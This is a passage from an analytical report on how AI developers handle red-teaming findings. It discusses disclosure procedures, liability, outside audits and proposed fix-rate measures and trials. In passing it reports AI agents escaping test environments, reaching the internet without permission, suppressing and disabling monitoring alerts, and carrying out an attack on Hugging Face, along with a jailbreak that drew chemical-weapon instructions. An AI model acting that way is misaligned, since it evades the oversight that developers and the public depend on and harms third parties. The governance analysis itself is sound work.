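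The disclosure deadlines are a clear improvement. OpenAI published its first six cases under the new procedure in September 2026, and the earliest had happened in October 2025. The appeal process is less convincing. An employee who wants an incident disclosed but is overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership, but senior executives had already turned down the two employees in the Times article. The appeal also covers only decisions about publication, so no one can use it to contest a release date.

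The order of events suggests that the attack changed decisions that warnings had not. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the attack had underscored their urgency. The company had a reason to play down the connection, but Astra's test results may well have led to some of the same measures. If so, the company was partly acting on a warning of harm that had not yet happened.

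OpenAI responded much more forcefully to a similar warning after the attack. In May and June, agents had reached the internet without permission, and the evaluation continued. On September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it did not resume until October 1, according to OpenAI. More capable models and closer public attention probably contributed to the stronger response, so what the company learned from the attack can't explain all of it.

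Nobody knows how long this caution will last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of delaying for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last and how thorough they are.

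### How liability pulls in two directions

The threat of a lawsuit can lead to too many warnings. If a company that makes clinical software leaves out a warning and a patient is harmed, a lawyer can argue that the warning would have prevented it. An unnecessary warning does the company almost no harm, because doctors lose the time spent closing it. Kesselheim, Cresswell and colleagues argued in *Health Affairs* in 2011 that fear of lawsuits helps explain why clinical software warns so much. In the threshold for responding to an alarm, the company bears little of C and fears a large M, so it warns even when the danger is very unlikely.

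An AI developer's position is different because the developer itself receives the warning. Many lawsuits over harm depend partly on whether the defendant could have foreseen it. A dated transcript of a model breaking out of a test environment is good evidence that its developer could have foreseen a later escape. A finding can therefore become a liability as soon as someone records it, unless the developer acts on it.

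On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims.

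Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites an OpenAI report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and turned off monitoring, and later OpenAI research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards as evidence of its openness.

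Other developers could conclude that they should publish less, but California also objects to what OpenAI withheld. According to Xinhua, the company told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public. The attorney general also accuses it of refusing to give investigators detailed information. A company that keeps its findings private may therefore have to explain why it withheld them, as well as the findings themselves.

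Whether liability encourages developers to look for failures depends on how courts treat a company that didn't look. Suppose a failure has a 2% chance of causing harm and costs $3 million to fix. If it causes harm, a court would award $100 million against a company that didn't know about it, and $300 million against one that knew and did nothing.

| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
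| Does not look for the failure | 2% × $100 million = $2 million |
| Finds the failure and fixes it | $3 million |
| Finds the failure and leaves it | 2% × $300 million = $6 million |

Not testing is the cheapest choice unless the court would also award $300 million against a company that skipped ordinary testing. In that case, not testing would cost $6 million on average, and finding and fixing the failure would be cheapest. The incentive to test therefore depends partly on whether courts expect developers to test. California alleges that OpenAI both missed signs and ignored them, so it is in effect asking the court to hold the company responsible for both.

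Automated red-teaming can leave a developer with thousands of transcripts that nobody has read. A plaintiff could argue that the company should have known what was in its files. A cautious lawyer might then recommend running fewer tests or deleting old results, which would be bad for safety. Anthropic, for example, needed old records when it later searched for missed incidents.

The size of the penalty also matters. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, far too little to justify delaying a major release. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total much larger. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and to order changes in how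 the company operates, either of which could influence OpenAI more than a small fine.

### Pressure from auditors and the law

Outsiders can make a failure harder to ignore by publishing it. One of the few studies comparing companies that faced such publicity with companies that did not is now several years old. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It named the three companies whose products it tested and found that all three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

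In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs of members of parliament and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
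| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit all released new versions within seven months of it, and all improved substantially. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, had error rates about as high as the named companies had before those releases. This is good evidence that the audit influenced the repairs, since general progress in the technology should have helped all five companies.

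The comparison is weaker because the researchers did not test Amazon and Kairos the first time, and both may have started out worse and improved since. The named companies also knew which kind of photographs the researchers had used, so they could have improved more on that test than in ordinary use. The audit also had advantages that a failure case from a language model usually lacks. It produced a single error rate that anyone could understand, and a company could fix the problem without giving up anything its customers wanted.

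A more recent outside review addressed questions that were harder to measure. In October 2026, the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

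METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reviewer with this kind of access can catch problems that a reader of system cards would miss. But METR cannot order Anthropic to improve its monitoring or delay a model, and it needed Anthropic's cooperation to see the withheld material. Its review also creates less competitive pressure than *Gender Shades* did, because it doesn't rank Anthropic against other developers.

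The law applies to some findings but does not require developers to fix every failure they know about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the danger is that a model will get around human oversight.

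California's law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and many red-teaming transcripts come from such evaluations. A developer could therefore have to report a model that evades monitoring during ordinary work by staff, but not the earlier audit transcript that gave warning of it.

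The EU law comes closer to requiring action. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks. A company that recorded such a risk and did nothing would struggle to show that it had complied. The duty does not cover flattery or most other ordinary failures, and even for severe risks the developer has considerable freedom to decide what response is adequate.

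### The case for leaving the decision to the company

Developers have good reasons to want this freedom. If an audit produced 50 findings and the company spent two weeks on each in turn, the model would come out almost two years late. Many findings are also too minor to be worth fixing, as Google's engineers concluded about many of their old warnings.

Delaying a release can also hurt people outside the company, much as the nearly unavoidable drug warning held up urgent treatment for some patients. An AI model that finds software flaws can be misused, but Mozilla used one to fix its browser, and some of those flaws could have stayed open longer if the model had been released later. A company that delays alone may also lose customers to a less careful competitor, which would leave those users no safer.

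A developer's staff usually know more than outsiders about what a failure means, how much a repair would cost and what else it might break. A regulator who reads one alarming transcript cannot easily tell whether the model fails that way once in ten conversations or once in a million. A strict legal duty to fix every recorded failure would also give developers a strong reason to record fewer of them.

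These arguments are strongest when the harm would be small or reversible and would fall largely on the company. The GPT-4o update roughly fits, because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and could restore the old version, although some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime. A developer that had to investigate every vague doubt before a routine update would release fewer improvements, and most of those doubts would probably prove unimportant.

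They are much weaker for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would have gained from an earlier release, while Hugging Face had no say and had to deal with the break-in. OpenAI could not undo the intrusion by restoring an earlier version of its model. For such dangers, it makes sense to give people who are not responsible for the release date the power to stop a test, and to have them explain in writing why they let it continue. OpenAI's August rules give safety and security teams part of that power. But those teams work for the company, so its executives can overrule them unless an outside body has the authority to intervene.

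## How to measure whether a finding changed a decision

New rules like OpenAI's may lead a company to act on more of its findings, but a list of repaired failures can't show whether the rules have that effect. The company might have made some of the repairs without the rules, and the list leaves out every failure it did not repair.

Most of an apparent effect can come from actions people would have taken anyway. In the blood pressure trial by Samal and colleagues, doctors often took a recommended action even when the software hid the alert. A hospital with no comparison group might have credited the alert with every recommended action that followed it, although about seven in ten would probably have happened without the alert.

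The same problem arises with the software flaws that companies found through Project Glasswing. By June 2026, the large firms with early access to Mythos Preview were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as in 2025. Other firms' disclosures also rose, so *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the firms with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could not use the model. Mosk estimated that access more than doubled disclosures and did not slow repairs. Outside researchers reported about half as many flaws in the code of the firms with access, which suggests those firms found some flaws that outsiders would otherwise have reported. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules.

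A count of repairs misses failures that were reported to the developer but not repaired. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, who manages AI safety research, emailed xAI about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

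### Measures a developer could keep

A developer can avoid losing cases by recording every flagged case when it arrives and tracking it until it is closed. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that organizations should track and prioritize findings, and check that fixes do not cause new problems. They write that without this, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". The table lists measures that such a record would make possible.

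| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Share read | Cases a person read ÷ cases flagged |
| Share confirmed | Cases confirmed as real failures ÷ cases read |
| Share assigned | Cases with a named owner ÷ cases confirmed |
| Share fixed | Cases fixed ÷ cases assigned |
| Time to fix | Time until the developer has fixed half of all confirmed cases |
| Return rate | Fixed failures that reappear in the next snapshot ÷ fixed failures retested |
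| Reasons for dismissal | Share of dismissals for each reason |
| Wrong dismissals | Dismissals that a second reviewer overturns ÷ dismissals rechecked |

Suppose a judge model flags 500 cases. Staff read 200, confirm 120, assign 60 and fix 30. The company can truthfully say that it fixed 50% of assigned cases, 25% of confirmed cases or 6% of flagged cases, so a fix rate means little unless the company also says what it divided by.

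Time to fix has to include failures that are still open. If a company fixes 20 of 100 failures within a week and never fixes the rest, the average for the fixed cases is under a week, although 80 failures remain. Some repairs are fast. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers had an attack that succeeded about half the time, so there was little reason to dispute the findings.

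To measure the return rate, the developer has to attack the repaired model again. *ARES* (2026) describes an automated system for finding and repairing a model's weaknesses. Its attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time in the first round and 4.3% of the time in a second round after the repair. According to the paper, trying to remove the remaining failures typically makes a model refuse too many harmless requests.

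A retest should also look for new problems caused by the fix. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), AI models repaired security weaknesses in code, and 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new weakness. Side effects of retraining a model could be easier to miss, because a model's behavior is harder to check than code.

Finding wrong dismissals takes a second reviewer, who should not know why the first one dismissed the case. If the second reviewer checks 100 random dismissals and overturns none, the true share of wrong dismissals could still be about 3%, or 150 cases out of 5,000. It makes sense to recheck a larger share of the dismissals that would be most dangerous if wrong.

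The results should also show whether the mistakes come from a few people. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed overrides by 62 clinicians and found that 37 of them had wrongly overridden at least three alerts, so correcting a few careless individuals would not have solved the problem.

### A high fix rate from easy cases

A team can raise its fix rate by flagging only failures it knows how to fix. Suppose two teams test the same model, which has 60 failures that are easy to fix, such as excessive flattery, and 40 that are hard to fix, such as hiding mistakes during long tasks.

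| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy failures flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Hard failures flagged | 0 | 40 |
| Easy failures fixed | 54 | 54 |
| Hard failures fixed | 0 | 10 |
| Fix rate | 90% | 64% |

Team B fixed everything that Team A fixed plus ten hard failures, but its fix rate is 26 percentage points lower. A manager who rewarded the higher rate would encourage Team B to stop looking for hard failures. Reporting fix rates separately by severity would help, if the people who rate severity do not benefit from a high fix rate. A developer could also plant known failures among the transcripts to see what share of the hard ones each team flags.

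### What companies have published

No AI developer or evaluator appears to publish these measures for failures found in AI models. Anthropic publishes some similar figures for Project Glasswing, including the number of software flaws that reviewers confirmed and the number that maintainers patched. This suggests that difficulty keeping records is not the main reason it publishes no such figures for its own models' failures, although it is easier to tell when a software flaw has been fixed.

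The nearest published count comes from METR (2025). Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, METR reviewed the company's tests of whether criminals could retrain it for dangerous uses. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as implemented, including five of the six most urgent. METR classed the sixth as only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published clear criteria for when a model counts as high-risk.

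These recommendations were about test methods, so the count does not measure how OpenAI handles failures. OpenAI had also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. Even with that limit, about half of the suggestions succeeded, but the limit excluded harder changes, much as Team A excluded hard failures.

Other disclosures give a total without a full breakdown of the outcomes. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in 2025. "Some" led to product changes, "some" to changes in policy enforcement, and "some" to further training of its filters. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and that the company escalated them to safety and security staff.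 The count of alerts is useful, but showing their effect would require a count of the decisions that followed.

### What hospitals learn from dismissals

A dismissal can reveal a fault in the warning. One hospital alert recommended insulin for emergency patients, and clinicians kept overriding it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Researchers investigated and found that the software was failing to detect some earlier doses.

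Comments like these are useful only if someone reads them, and clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 in one year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could summarize such comments. They chose eight alerts with 3,919 comments in total. Two physicians independently summarized the comments on each alert, and OpenAI's GPT-4 grouped the same comments by reason. Five experts rated all 24 summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

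On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated GPT-4's summaries 3.4 on average for completeness and the physicians' 2.7. Ratings for clarity, accuracy and usefulness were similar. In comments on an alert about preventing blood clots, clinicians had described the patient as "ambulatory", meaning able to walk. GPT-4's summary reflected this meaning, while one physician left it out and the other took it to mean an outpatient. But GPT-4 was sometimes too vague to be helpful. It produced the category "specific medical circumstances", whereas a physician pointed out that the alert had the timing of a blood test wrong.

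Liu and colleagues estimated that a newer version of GPT-4 could summarize a year of comments on 195 alerts for $8.17. Their study shows that AI can make it easier to learn from dismissals, but they did not test whether the summaries led the hospital to improve any alerts.

The method also depends on people writing something meaningful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of them and typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%. About 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as a row of Cs.

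An AI developer has far fewer reviewers and could ask more of them. It could offer a short list of reasons for not acting on a finding, such as that the judge model misread the transcript, the scenario was unrealistic, the case was a duplicate, or the failure was real but not worth fixing. Serious cases would still need a sentence of explanation. If reviewers repeatedly call a scenario unrealistic, its author can rewrite it. Someone with more authority should decide whether reviewers are right when they repeatedly call a failure not worth fixing.

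### Testing a warning without showing it

Hospitals can test an alert in silent mode, in which the software logs when the alert would appear but shows clinicians nothing. The hospital can then see how often the alert would interrupt people. In a four-week silent test at three emergency departments, alerts about care for seriously ill patients would have appeared 844 times in about 9,000 visits, according to *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool*.

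Silent mode can also catch a broken system before it affects anyone. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage that needed surgery. The model ranked a randomly chosen blocked kidney above an unblocked one 90% of the time on the original data but 50% of the time in the silent trial, no better than a coin toss. At the threshold they had chosen, it flagged every kidney as blocked.

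The main cause was the format of the image files. Once the researchers processed new images the same way as the old ones, accuracy rose to 85%, and after further training it reached 91% in a second silent trial. Doctors made all their decisions without seeing the predictions, so the failure harmed no patients.

The log is much less useful if nobody checks whether the alerts were right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer described checking the results against what was wrong with the patients.

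A period when alerts run without being shown can also provide a comparison group. *Effect of clinical decision support for severe hypercholesterolemia* compared 800 patients whose cholesterol alert appeared with 800 similar patients from an earlier period when it was hidden. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so randomly hiding some alerts within the same period, as in the blood pressure trial, gives stronger evidence.

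An AI developer could run a new judge model for several weeks without showing its flags to the training team, while a separate group reads a sample of the flags. This would show how many flags to expect, how many are real, and how many failures the training team fixes without being told about them. If the team fixes 20% of failures without the flags and 30% when it receives them, the flags account for only ten percentage points. The separate group would have to report any dangerous failure immediately, so this method suits only minor ones.

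### A trial a company could run

*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza et al., 2021) describes randomized trials of how to present alerts at NYU Langone Health in New York. The first trial tested new wording for a flu vaccine alert that kept reappearing until nurses dealt with it. The new wording told nurses that they could order the vaccine without a doctor's signature. The alert appeared 23.1 times per patient per day with the new wording and 23.6 times with the old. In another set of trials, neither different arguments nor added pictures significantly changed how often clinicians accepted an alert about helping patients stop smoking.

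The researchers then noticed that nurses did not realize a dismissed flu alert would come straight back. They removed the dismiss button, and alerts fell by 64%. They did not randomize this change because they were already confident it would help. An AI developer should likewise fix obvious faults, such as tickets without an owner, and save trials for questions on which informed people disagree.

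One such question is whether a ticket leads to more repairs than a score table. A trial could work as follows:

1. Reviewers outside the training team confirm the failures and group those that seem to have the same cause.
2. They take out the severe failures, using criteria written in advance. These always go to a named owner with the full transcript.
3. A program randomly assigns each remaining group to a row in a score table or to a ticket with a transcript and an owner.
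4. After 90 days, people who do not know which presentation each group received check whether the developer has fixed it, and test the next snapshot.

If the developer fixes 20% of the groups in the table and 30% of those with tickets, the best estimate is that tickets raise the fix rate by ten percentage points. The difference may understate the effect, because retraining a model to fix a failure with a ticket could also fix one in the table. The developer should therefore record which failure prompted each change. This design measures the effect of how failures are presented. To measure the effect of knowing about a failure, the developer would also need to log a third set, of minor failures, without showing them to anyone who decides on fixes.

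The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two fix rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5% (the significance level). The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (its power). For a rise from 20% to 30%, n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 per group. A rise to 40% would need only about 80 per group, and a rise to 25% about 1,090.

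The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If a company gives each reviewer only one kind of presentation, cases with the same reviewer will tend to have similar outcomes, and the company has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per reviewer and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With ten cases per reviewer and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs about 420 cases per group. Cases with the same cause are much more alike, because one repair may fix them all. With ten cases per cause and a ρ of 0.5, it would need about 1,600, which is why the reviewers should group cases by cause first and count each group once.

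If every reviewer used both presentations, similar outcomes within a reviewer would no longer be a problem, but habits could carry over from one presentation to the other. The nurses in the flu trial probably saw both versions of the alert, which may have hidden part of any difference between them. In the smoking trials, the researchers randomized whole clinics and later found that the groups had differed from the start, with acceptance rates of 26% in one and 21% in the others. A developer should therefore compare the groups' past fix rates before it begins.

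### Objections to measuring

A developer releases only a few major models a year, and all cases from one release share the same staff and deadline. The trial can still compare cases within a release, but the result may not apply to the next release. Few audits will produce 580 distinct minor failures, so the trial would probably need cases from several releases, or from several companies using the same design.

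Delays are too rare for a trial of this kind. A company could instead ask the people who approve a release to write down their decision before and after they read the audit's findings. A change from "release" to "wait" would be fairly direct evidence that the findings affected the decision. People who expect others to read their answers might write something noncommittal the first time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

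Developers have good reason to withhold a transcript that explains how to misuse a model, but less reason to withhold the number of failures they fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organization publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. Outside evaluators can also check confidential evidence. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published its review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

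This access still depends on the companies' consent. METR reviewed OpenAI's tests under a nondisclosure agreement and says OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft. METR did not change its conclusions. A company worried about lawsuits may also resist publishing a count of known failures it left unfixed.

Staff who know managers are watching the fix rate may split one easy repair into several, rate serious failures as minor, or mark a case as fixed without retesting it. Even when a measure improves honestly, the outcome it is meant to reflect may not improve. After NYU removed the dismiss button, the flu alert appeared far less often, which spared nurses many interruptions. But there was no sign that more patients got the vaccine. The vaccination measure at discharge was 87.7%, compared with 90.8% during the earlier trial.

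A developer can make the numbers harder to manipulate by keeping them out of bonus decisions and publishing the return rate and wrong dismissals beside the fix rate. An outside evaluator should choose which fixes and dismissals to recheck, because a company that chose its own sample could leave out the doubtful ones.
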